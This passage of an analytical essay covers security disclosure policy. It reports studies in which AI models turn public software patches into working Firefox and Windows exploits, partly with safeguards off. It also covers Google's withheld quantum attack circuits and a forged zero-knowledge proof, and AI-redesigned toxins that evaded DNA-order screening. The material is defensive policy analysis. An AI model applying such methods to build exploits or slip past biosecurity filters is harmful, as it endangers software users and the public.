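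Those comparisons can't prove that the code caused the attacks. People write exploit code for the flaws that are easiest or most profitable to use, and attackers might have chosen the same ones anyway. Sometimes the code is public because an attack was already under way. The sensors also count attempts against machines that may not run the software. Still, several measures give similar results, and none shows a benefit from publishing code before a patch. Kenna recommended that finders allow extra time after the patch as well, and praised Project Zero's additional 30 days.

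### How a patch points to its flaw

Most repairs change only a small part of a program. If a programmer adds a check for text that is too long, a reader can infer that the old version accepted such text, and can see where. In an open-source project, anyone can read the change as soon as it enters the public code, often before a new version is ready to install. The programmer may also have added a test to show that the fault is gone, and a reader can learn from it what used to trigger the fault.

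Project Zero treats a public change to the source code as disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix. With closed-source software, outsiders see only the compiled program, which lacks the names and structure that make code readable. They can still compare the versions before and after the fix to find what changed, but working out what the change means used to take specialists a long time.

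That difficulty protected users who were slow to update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, give the example of WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. An organisation that patched within a few weeks was usually in time.

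### AI models that start from the patch

Xiao and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured how much of that protection remains. They took 18 security fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. For each fix, they gave the AI models the code change, the maker's severity rating, and copies of the program before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and did not see the original bug report. A crash counted only if it happened in the old version and not in the repaired one.

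Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced such a crash for 14 of the 18 fixes, the first in about 12 minutes. It then turned eight of the flaws into working exploits that could read a file the program should not have been able to reach. It finished the first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla released versions containing these fixes a median of 19 days after the changes became public.

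Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.8 caused crashes for 11 fixes but wrote only two exploits. Xiao and colleagues also repeated the crash test 50 times for each fix. Mythos Preview caused a crash every time for seven of them, so an attacker would not have needed repeated attempts on those.

For Windows, where the source code is secret, Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview crashed the system using 18 of the flaws. It turned eight into full exploits, which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine and cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had told customers that attackers were unlikely, or less likely, to exploit 14 of the 21. The model caused crashes with 13 of those 14 and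 took full control with one, so organisations that use such ratings to prioritise patches may be patching some flaws too late.

The experiments left out much of what a real attacker has to do, such as finding victims, reaching their computers and avoiding detection. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser and its defences. An attacker can use the Windows flaws only if they can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic had also switched off its safeguards and told the models that every change they were given repaired a security flaw.

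Epoch AI, a research group, removed some of these limits in October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model, against the complete Firefox browser in an update titled *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*. The model had only the information public on each version's release date, and had to work out for itself which fixes were worth pursuing. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until it ships them, but the model recognised them anyway (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026).

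GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so an AI company can't cut off an attacker who uses one.

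The price of $1,000 covers only the successful attacks. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The published fix wasn't enough for the model to attack the most recent versions, which also required a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder. They spent about another $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser, without success.

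Anthropic's study covers many flaws and two kinds of software but only parts of an attack, while Epoch's covers a nearly complete attack, but on only one browser. Together they are strong evidence that a moderately funded attacker can turn a public fix to a popular program into a working exploit within a day or two. They don't show how often this will happen. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model built 948 working exploits for Linux kernel flaws, far more than most criminals could use.

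Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Lbath and colleagues' review of public records found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a "Black October" of critical disclosures, including the PHP flaws, that strained the specialists who respond to break-ins, but he sees much of the activity as people hurrying to repair the internet. Attackers may be slow to adopt the new methods, or may have enough victims with the old ones, but defenders would be unwise to rely on either.

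### Comparing the exploit with the rollout

Suppose a company manages updates on 1,000 Windows computers with Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service. Xiao and colleagues report that the service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of computers and forces a restart on day 11. Assume it offers the patch at a steady pace for the first week and reaches the last 10% by day 11. A computer-day is one day that one computer is open to attack after attackers have an exploit.

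| Exploit ready after | If users restart as soon as they get the patch | If nobody restarts until day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3,570 computer-days | 10,500 computer-days |
| 3 days | 1,630 computer-days | 8,000 computer-days |
| 14 days | 0 | 0 |

When attackers needed two weeks to build an exploit, this company was safe no matter how long its users put off restarting. If an exploit is ready in 12 hours, almost every computer is still vulnerable, and users' restarting habits make a threefold difference.

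The company also gains much more by updating faster than by slowing attackers a little. If attackers need 24 hours instead of 12, exposure in the better case falls from 3,570 to 3,110 computer-days. If the company halves the rollout time instead, exposure falls to 1,560. Obscuring a patch so that it takes twice as long to analyse might have delayed attackers by weeks in 2020, but now delays them by hours.

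With open-source programs, attackers can also start before there is anything to install. If a fix is public for 19 days before the release, and attackers have an exploit within an hour, 1,000 users accumulate about 19,000 computer-days of exposure while they wait. That is more than five times the Windows company's exposure during its whole rollout in the better case. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a roughly monthly to a weekly schedule. If every fix went into the next weekly release, the wait would add at most 7,000 computer-days.

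These figures measure the opportunity for attack, and most of the exposed computers will never be attacked. Multiplying the figures by the chance that somebody attacks, as in the rollout model used earlier, would give the expected harm.

### The dispute over the 90-day custom

In November 2026, two of the organisations that report the most serious flaws announced shorter disclosure deadlines within four days of each other. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it had been fixed, and would shorten that period to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline for reports made from January 2027 from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

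Both gave as a reason how often different people find the same flaw. If attackers are likely to find a flaw during the embargo, a long embargo helps the maker keep its schedule more than it protects users. Silvanovich added that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can't negotiate with makers over each one. It will still record whether a flaw is fixed, but this no longer affects the disclosure date.

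The new rule removes the 30 days for installation, so its effects depend on how fast the maker works. The table shows how many days after reporting a flaw Project Zero publishes the details, ignoring extensions.

| Fix released on | Old policy | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Day 50 | 80 | 90 | 60 | 30, before the fix |
| Day 80 | 110 | 90 | 60, before the fix | 30, before the fix |
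| Day 120 | 90, before the fix | 90, before the fix | 60, before the fix | 30, before the fix |

If a maker repairs a flaw in 20 days, the details now come out 40 days later than they used to, unless the maker asks Project Zero to publish sooner. The change puts little new pressure on fast makers until 2028. The terms in the last column are severe for slow makers. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021. At that speed, the average fix would arrive three weeks after the details.

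Makers told Project Zero that an abrupt change would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands. They also expected that they would have to fix flaws with a deadline before worse ones without, and that companies that couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying. Silvanovich partly agreed and phased the deadlines in over more than a year. But the complaint about priorities will still apply in 2028 unless other finders adopt similar deadlines. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects also can't hire more programmers. Anthropic says it will include a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where possible, and will agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project.

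Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws did attackers little good, because turning a report into a working attack took substantial skill, and anyone with that skill could have found another flaw to use. The experiments on patches have greatly weakened the claim about skill, since an AI model can now supply much of it and a report contains more than a patch does. The claim that attackers could find other flaws is now stronger, because the same models also find flaws unaided. Carrying out the threat to publish is therefore more dangerous than it was, and keeping a flaw secret until the deadline protects users less. A 30-day deadline is defensible if nearly all makers meet it. If a fifth of them miss it, Project Zero will give attackers new targets far more often than it did when it published 60 unfixed flaws in a decade.

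The two organisations disagree about what should happen after the fix. Silvanovich regards a wait after the patch as pointless and even harmful, because attackers can work out the details almost immediately while users think the flaw is still secret. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Silvanovich's view suits Firefox, where attackers could turn a public fix into an exploit for about $1,000. Anthropic's makes more sense for software whose patches are harder to exploit this way. Epoch spent $100,000 trying to do so with Chrome and failed, so a full explanation might still give an attacker useful information. A finder could decide case by case, by giving a cheap model the patch and seeing how close it comes to an exploit.

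Anthropic allows an extra 15 days for less serious flaws, while Project Zero sets the same deadline for all flaws. Project Zero argues that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely he is to find the flaw. That is true, but expected harm depends on both the damage and the likelihood. A single deadline is reasonable for Project Zero, which says it reports only flaws of substantial severity, but it would work poorly for a service that reports everything it finds.

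#### Hiding the fix until release

Ament and colleagues recommend that open-source projects keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove the 19-day gap in the Firefox example. Vague descriptions in public code no longer help much, so the change would have to be kept private too. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy has made similar proposals, including private development, continuous release of new versions, and filters that block an attack before it reaches the unpatched program.

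When a fix is developed privately, fewer people can check it, and an incomplete fix may leave the flaw open or add another. Companies that build on the code still need the fix early, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, as Chainguard showed with PHP. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. Secrecy also ends at release, when anyone can compare the new program with the old. Private development is worthwhile for a project that can prepare a release in a few days and whose users update automatically, but a project whose fixes must pass through twenty distributors will gain less from it.

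#### Updating faster

Automatic updates help against every attacker, including one who already knew of the flaw. Kenna found that organisations took 15 days to repair half their flaws in Google products and 28 days for Microsoft's, but more than 800 days for Linux. It attributed the faster repairs to Google and Microsoft's frequent automatic updates and well-established disclosure programmes. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Microsoft can repair some flaws in a running system without waiting for a restart.

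Companies stagger their updates, though, to limit the damage if one is faulty. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Rolling out an update over seven days gives a company time to notice the first failures and stop, but an hour may be too short. Companies can get some of the benefits of both speed and caution by updating the machines most exposed to the internet first. They can also keep security fixes separate from new features, so that each fix has less to test and less that can go wrong.

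#### Publishing because defenders have AI too

Project Zero's original case for publishing details of a flaw was that defenders needed them more than attackers did. An attacker will spend weeks studying one patch, but a network administrator with hundreds to install can't. The details help administrators choose what to install first and let outsiders check whether the fix works. Project Zero has seen several first fixes that were incomplete or created another flaw.

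AI makes this information more useful to defenders, because a model can turn a published report into a detection rule or a test of a company's own systems. Defenders also depend less on the finder, since they can ask a model to explain the patch. Models now write fixes as well as attacks. OpenAI gave Mozilla suggested repairs along with the 81 new Firefox flaws its model found. Anthropic and OpenAI also give selected defenders early access to their strongest models, through programmes such as Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability, which limits how long this advantage can last.

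Analysis was the bottleneck for attackers, but most defenders are held up by installing the patch. A company that fully understands a flaw still has to update 1,000 computers. Publishing details is therefore most useful to defenders who can act on them before the patch is widely installed, such as a company that filters traffic for thousands of websites.

The strongest response combines faster updates with private preparation of fixes, which together shorten both parts of the patch gap. Deadlines matter mainly because they push companies to invest in both. Details of the flaw should be published once users have had a fair chance to update, or sooner if there are signs that attackers already have them.

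### Devices that cannot be updated

None of this helps the owner of a machine that will get the patch late or never. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household equipment. Some run software that only the manufacturer can change, and some have to stay on. A factory that stops for maintenance twice a year leaves a new flaw unpatched for three months on average, and for up to six. Organisations in Kenna's data took 908 days to repair half their flaws in products from Siemens, which makes industrial equipment.

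The maker of such a device may be unable to use the time a deadline gives it. Anthropic says it will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy. By the summer of 2025, Project Zero had extended its deadlines in ten of 2,103 cases. Spectre and a related processor flaw, Meltdown, were given 216 days, and four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems were given between 136 and 174 days. The team says it will keep making rare exceptions, but it encourages every maker to plan for disclosure before a patch is ready, since attackers may find the flaw first.

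An extension is useful only if someone uses the extra time to reduce the risk. If a device can't be patched, its owner can disconnect it from the internet, switch off the faulty feature, place a filter in front of the device or replace it. The finder and the maker should first tell owners which models are affected and which of these steps will work. They can then decide when to publish full details based on how many owners have acted. If owners can't do anything, publishing a working attack leaves them exposed, like the landlords whose master keys Matt Blaze showed how to copy.

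Often the finder has no choice about the timing. Many devices contain copies of common software such as the Linux kernel, and the software's maintainers have to release a fix for the servers and phones that can use it. Withholding the fix to protect an infusion pump that can't use it would leave millions of computers open to attack. But the public fix shows attackers what is wrong with the pump. The pump's owner may not know that it contains the software, so manufacturers should give buyers a list of components, and hospitals should treat a patch for any of those components as a warning about the device.

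Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of flaws by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors and by adding protections that block whole classes of attack. This takes years and doesn't protect equipment already in use. It matters most for products that will be hard to update later, because a flaw in a factory controller may last as long as the factory, while one in a browser may last weeks.

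## Publishing part of the work and withholding the rest

Researchers who find a weakness, or build a defence against it, can limit what they publish, when they publish it, and who sees it. They can hold the work back until a repair is in place, or announce the conclusion without the method. For some claims, they can also prove that the conclusion is true without showing how they reached it. Under managed access, they give the details only to vetted people. All of these approaches fail if outsiders work out the missing part before defenders are ready.

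OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and released a version with 124 million. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI used the pauses to look for misuse and to let other researchers study how to detect the model's text. The two Brown students published their copy in August, so anyone could run a full-size model more than two months before OpenAI released its own. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it couldn't tell whether the delay had worked or the danger had been small to begin with.

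The team behind Grover, a fake-news generator, argued for releasing it. In the team's tests, Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. Withholding Grover would therefore have denied defenders the best detector.

### Google's proof without the circuits

In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google found a better way to add points on an elliptic curve with a quantum computer. Point addition accounts for most of the computation in an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, and his method cut the resources the attack needs by about a factor of ten. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that he thought a machine able to run the attack probably wouldn't exist within a few years, but he put the chance above 10%. If it did, some companies would still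 be using elliptic-curve cryptography, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

As a compromise, at the end of March 2026 the team published how many qubits and operations the attack would need but withheld the circuits, the instructions a quantum computer would follow. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* argues that defenders need these estimates because they may wait too long to act if they think the attack requires more than it does. Defenders can replace their cryptography without the circuits. The paper also points out that under coordinated disclosure, finders often wait longer to publish flaws that are hard to fix, as this one is. Google consulted the US government before publishing, and Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow its example.

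Google also had to persuade people that its numbers were right. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that thieves will soon be able to steal it can do damage even if false. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes a proof that the program ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

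Google's program took a secret circuit as input instead of secret numbers. It ran the circuit on 9,024 test cases, checked each answer, and counted the qubits and the Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. An ordinary computer can do this because it can simulate a point-addition circuit one case at a time, whereas the attack needs a quantum computer to run a vast number of cases in superposition. The program finished only if every answer was right and both counts stayed within stated limits. The proof showed that the program had finished, so Google must have had a circuit that passed these checks.

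Google generated the test cases from a digital fingerprint of the circuit to avoid choosing easy ones. A circuit that failed on one case in a hundred would have had almost no chance of passing all 9,024 tests. One that failed on one in a thousand would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, and a dishonest prover could keep making trivial changes to it, each producing a new set of tests, until it passed. This matters little because the attack still works if the circuit occasionally gives a wrong answer.

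The proof did reveal the general type of circuit and that it processed the numbers in blocks. Neither fact would have surprised a specialist, since other recent designs had both features.

### The forged proof and the rebuilt circuits

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to forge and publish a proof of a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. The circuit appeared to use 1,164 qubits and, impossibly, no Toffoli gates. One bug let it perform Toffoli operations without the program counting them, and another let it erase information in a way that a quantum computer can't. Google's original software accepted the forgery, and nobody could have distinguished it from a proof of a real improvement.

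Google fixed the bugs and revised its paper on 15 April. The bugs didn't affect its estimates, because Google did have a real circuit. But until the repair, anyone who accepted the proof was in effect taking Google's word for it. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems, rather than removing the need for it. The firm found the bugs because Google had published its checking program with good instructions.

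On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published comparable circuits in full. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports about 1.5% more qubits than Google's circuits and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. As earlier researchers in the field had done, he released the code so that others could reproduce the result. He left Google's arguments for secrecy aside.

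Gidney says that Schrottenloher found the key ideas in Google's earlier papers. The most demanding step in point addition is a multiplication. Four months before announcing the proof, Google's team had published a way to multiply with fewer qubits in work on a different algorithm. The team knew that anyone who connected the two papers could work out what it had withheld, and did not expect the secret to last the year.

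Other researchers were already working on the same problem. On 2 April, three days after Google submitted its paper, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) submitted *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*. They almost certainly didn't write it in response. Trail of Bits used an idea from it to reduce the number of qubits in its forgery.

Google's announcement also attracted new people to the problem. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, tried to improve a point-addition circuit. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. By 26 July the best score was less than half that of Google's circuit. The contest set a slightly easier task than the real attack requires, but a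 circuit adapted to the real task still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits.

| Point-addition circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6 million in fact | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
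| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Contest circuit, adapted to the real attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation worked on both Google's paper and the contest. Long and colleagues say they published openly to support reproducible research, better estimates of the risk and a timely move to post-quantum cryptography. They stress that their circuits are not a working attack, because the circuits leave out error correction and have not been tested as part of the complete algorithm.

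### The arguments for and against a secret proof

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the day his paper appeared and gave three reasons why researchers should simply publish such work. Announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. Criminals and governments can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the answer. Gidney concluded that "the benefits are negligible, and the costs are many."

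The case for withholding the circuits is that the harm from publishing them could be very large and irreversible. A thief who forges a single signature can empty a cryptocurrency account, and the owner usually has no bank to reverse the payment. Nobody can recall a published circuit either. When Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, heard about Google's plan, he thought of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In 1940 they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer, although physicists had published openly on fission only a year earlier. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson wondered whether quantum computing would soon reach the same point.

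Cryptographers and security specialists he respected disagreed strongly. They told him that decades of experience had taught their field to publish, and that if publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, perhaps those people needed to be frightened.

The comparison with 1940 also fits Google's choice badly. Frisch and Peierls had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, when physicists had assumed it would need tons. Google published the same kind of estimate, the number of qubits required. If it had followed their example, it would have withheld that number, and defenders would have lost the warning. Frisch and Peierls had no defence to recommend to the public, whereas owners of vulnerable systems can move to post-quantum cryptography.

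Aaronson also doubted that the secret would last, since other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed. A reader of his blog recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack on conventional cryptography without giving the details, and somebody else worked them out within a week. Other readers wondered whether Google was protecting its commercial lead. Google didn't give that as a reason, but outsiders can't easily tell caution from self-interest when a company withholds a valuable method.

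### Whether two months was worth anything

The secret lasted nine weeks. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run the attack in March or June, so the delay protected no one's money. To protect any, the secret would have had to last until such a machine existed, and then for as long as people kept using the old cryptography. If the machine arrives in 2032, its owner can choose among Schrottenloher's circuits, those from the contest, and any others published by then.

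Secrecy could also have slowed the people designing quantum computers. Engineers at IonQ adapted Schrottenloher's published circuits to their planned hardware. Gamble and Roetteler (2026) estimate that their version of the complete attack needs about 1,450 qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates, whereas Google's needed up to 70 million gates with the same number of qubits. Open publication therefore reduced the number of gates the attack needs. But defenders also learned from it that they had less margin than they thought, and a delay of two months is small in a project that takes years.

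The proof was more useful than an unsupported estimate because strangers could check Google's warning, at least once Google had fixed the bugs. The compromise was worthwhile if the objections would otherwise have kept the whole result unpublished for a year, but it had almost no benefit over publishing the circuits in March.

One experiment can't show that every such secret will be discovered, especially since Google had already published the main clue. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about sixteen years. But IBM didn't announce that it had a secret attack, and it didn't face a hundred contestants using AI agents.

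### Microsoft's Paraphrase Project

The project began as a case study that Horvitz and Wittmann prepared with the protein designer David Baker for an October 2023 workshop on AI and biosecurity. The DNA companies' filters missed almost all of their rewritten toxins. Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council, came to the workshop carrying the paper. Horvitz remembers him saying, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*.

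Only a small group at the workshop had learned of the problem. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested the program on 10,000 redesigned versions of a toxin and found that it caught almost none. According to Microsoft, when the group had to decide whom else to tell, it reasoned that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be worth including. This let the group recruit the experts it needed without giving the idea to people who would not have thought of it themselves.

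The group worked in confidence for ten months. Horvitz asked Microsoft's security specialists how they handled zero-days, and the group modelled its plan on the emergency teams that coordinate software repairs. Senior staff at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, took part. While the screening companies changed their programs, Horvitz and Wittmann acted as attackers and produced difficult test sequences for each company to classify. The Tech reports that the repaired programs caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences. The group waited to publish until suppliers had widely adopted the repairs.

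The group then spent weeks discussing what to publish with government agencies and biosecurity specialists. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that some wanted full transparency, so that researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, because the group feared that a malicious reader would reproduce the work.

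The group chose managed access, giving its sensitive data and software to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

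The arrangement also allows for the release of material once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

#### Criticism and laboratory tests

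Outside experts mostly praised the repairs but questioned how dangerous the weakness had been. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said society should take the risk seriously, but pointed out that the study did not address whether anyone could make the redesigned proteins. He added that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought people should be aware of the problem but not alarmed.

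*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) has since answered part of Krasnogor's question through laboratory tests on harmless proteins that stood in for toxins. AI could redesign a protein so that its predicted structure resembled the original's, but the new protein did not necessarily work. The researchers concluded that the AI systems of the time could not reliably redesign a protein so that it kept its function and escaped detection. Testing the designs also took considerable time, skill and money, which an attacker would need as well.

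Horvitz and Wittmann helped produce these results, which came out in May 2025, five months before the *Science* paper. The group therefore knew, when it published, that the danger was less immediate than its simulations had suggested. That was better than the false alarm over the new botulinum toxin in 2013. Keeping quiet for ten months was still justified, because the group didn't have these results when it began the repairs.

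#### How access has worked since

In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported a harder test of the repaired programs in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They found that two of the four programs performed well without further changes and that the other two improved after upgrades. But they warned that better design tools could make the current kind of screening ineffective, and called for urgent work on alternatives. They again withheld the supporting data from the public and directed requests to IBBIS.

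The new study shows that the group could build on its own data, but it doesn't show whether managed access works for outsiders. Its thirteen authors include all twelve people who wrote the original paper. Wittmann and colleagues don't say how many other researchers have asked for the data, how many the committee refused or how long applicants waited. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether IBBIS is giving outside researchers useful access or mostly keeping them out.

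### Comparing the two cases

| | Google's circuits | Paraphrase Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed the details in order to defend | Almost nobody, since the cost was warning enough | The companies that write and use screening software |
| How easily others could reconstruct them | Nine weeks, from published papers | A few hours, for some experts who had the idea |
| Whether a remedy was ready | It existed, but will take years to install | Suppliers had widely adopted it |
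| How long the secret had to last | Until people stop using the old cryptography | About ten months for the main repair |

Google's plan looks sensible if one considers only who needed the circuits. Its weakness was that the secret had to last for years, and it lasted nine weeks. Experts could have reconstructed the Microsoft group's secret much faster, but the group needed to keep it for less than a year and never announced that it had one. The group also gave the few people who could carry out the repair everything they needed.

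Once the repairs were in place, less depended on managed access. The published paper revealed the general idea, and a skilled reader could repeat much of the work without asking IBBIS for access. The withheld files would mainly help someone who understands the idea but can't carry it out. They could also show which sequences the repaired programs still miss. That is a good reason to restrict them, but restricting them would not have been enough to protect DNA screening if the repairs had failed.

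There was also no equivalent of Google's proof in biology. A zero-knowledge proof can support only claims that a computer program can check. It could not have shown that a redesigned toxin was poisonous, because toxicity has to be tested in a laboratory.

### Choosing what to withhold

A publisher should start by listing the people who have to act and what each of them needs. Owners of cryptocurrency need a deadline and a replacement, while a company that screens DNA orders needs examples its software misses. If a small group needs the details and everyone else needs only the conclusion, the two groups can receive different versions.

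The publisher should then compare how long the secret has to last with how long it is likely to last. Suppose a repair takes ten months and outsiders are equally likely to reconstruct the missing part in any month. The secret has an even chance of lasting through the repair if outsiders would take about 14 months on average to reconstruct it. For a 90% chance, the average would have to be about 95 months, or nearly eight years. Few secrets in a busy field are that safe, so the publisher should also have a warning ready to send to everyone affected if the missing part is discovered early.

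Researchers should also check how much they have already revealed. A trusted specialist who tries to guess the method from the announcement should also be given the team's earlier papers and talks, which may contain more clues. Google's team already knew that its earlier paper gave away the key idea, but a team that has overlooked such a connection could find it this way before deciding whether the method is worth withholding.

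#### Which form suits which problem

Delay is the simplest choice when somebody is already working on a repair and can say roughly when it will be ready. It also draws the least attention, because nobody outside has to know there is anything to find. It is a poor choice when nobody is working on a repair, because the publisher then has no reason to expect conditions to improve.

Publishing a conclusion without the method works for a warning that people can easily act on, such as advice to stop using an old cipher. If acting on it is difficult or expensive, they will reasonably want evidence. An independent laboratory or a few outside experts can then check the result confidentially and sign the announcement.

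A zero-knowledge proof is worth considering only if a program can test the claim, the audience is unlikely to trust experts, and the secret doesn't have to last long. In the weeks before a patch, for example, one might help a researcher convince the customers of a sceptical software company that a flaw is real. Whoever uses one should publish the checking program first and pay people to forge a proof with it. Trail of Bits adds that a proof can show people that patching is important, but doesn't replace publishing the details later, because defenders use them and other researchers build on them.

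Managed access suits details that a limited number of known people need for a long time. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes it for the design tools themselves. The main weakness of managed access is that every approved user becomes another possible source of a leak. If each of 50 users has a 1% chance of losing the files in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 39%. Researchers who only want to know how well a new screening program performs don't need a copy of the files, so it is safer to keep the files in one place and let researchers send in their software to be tested on them.

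#### Who decides on access

Researchers shouldn't decide alone who may see the withheld part of their work. They may want to protect their reputation or their next paper, and a critic trying to prove them wrong needs the data more than an admirer does. A committee should include people who understand the science, people who understand misuse, and someone from the group that needs the details for defence.

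IBBIS is more independent than Microsoft would have been, but it isn't fully independent, because one of its staff helped write the paper and Microsoft pays for the programme. Rejected applicants should be able to appeal to someone with no ties to the paper or to Microsoft. The committee should also set a deadline for its answers and publish each year how many requests it received, approved and refused. It needs a way to assess applicants who don't work for a well-known institution, since judging by affiliation will favour large universities in rich countries.

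#### When restrictions end

Every restriction should have a review date and an event that ends it. It might end when suppliers have installed a repair, when a treatment exists, or when somebody else has published the same thing. In its description, Microsoft says that IBBIS can release material when risks subside, but it gives no date or test for deciding that they have. It would be better to release the material on the review date unless the committee gives written reasons for withholding it. The committee can publish a summary of those reasons without revealing the hazard.

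If someone else publishes an equivalent of the withheld part, keeping it secret protects very little, and the publisher should usually release it. In September 2026, Long and colleagues still described Google's circuits as unpublished, although the contest had produced better ones. Releasing them now would give attackers almost nothing, and anyone could check them against the fingerprint that Google published with its proof.

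## Giving defenders an AI model before everyone else

An AI model that finds software flaws can usually help someone exploit them too, so its developer can't publish only the defensive part. The developer can instead let defenders use the model before attackers have anything as good. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call this strategy differential access, a term they and their colleagues introduced in 2025. Besides keeping the model from attackers, the developer has to get it to the defenders who matter most and help them use it, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it.

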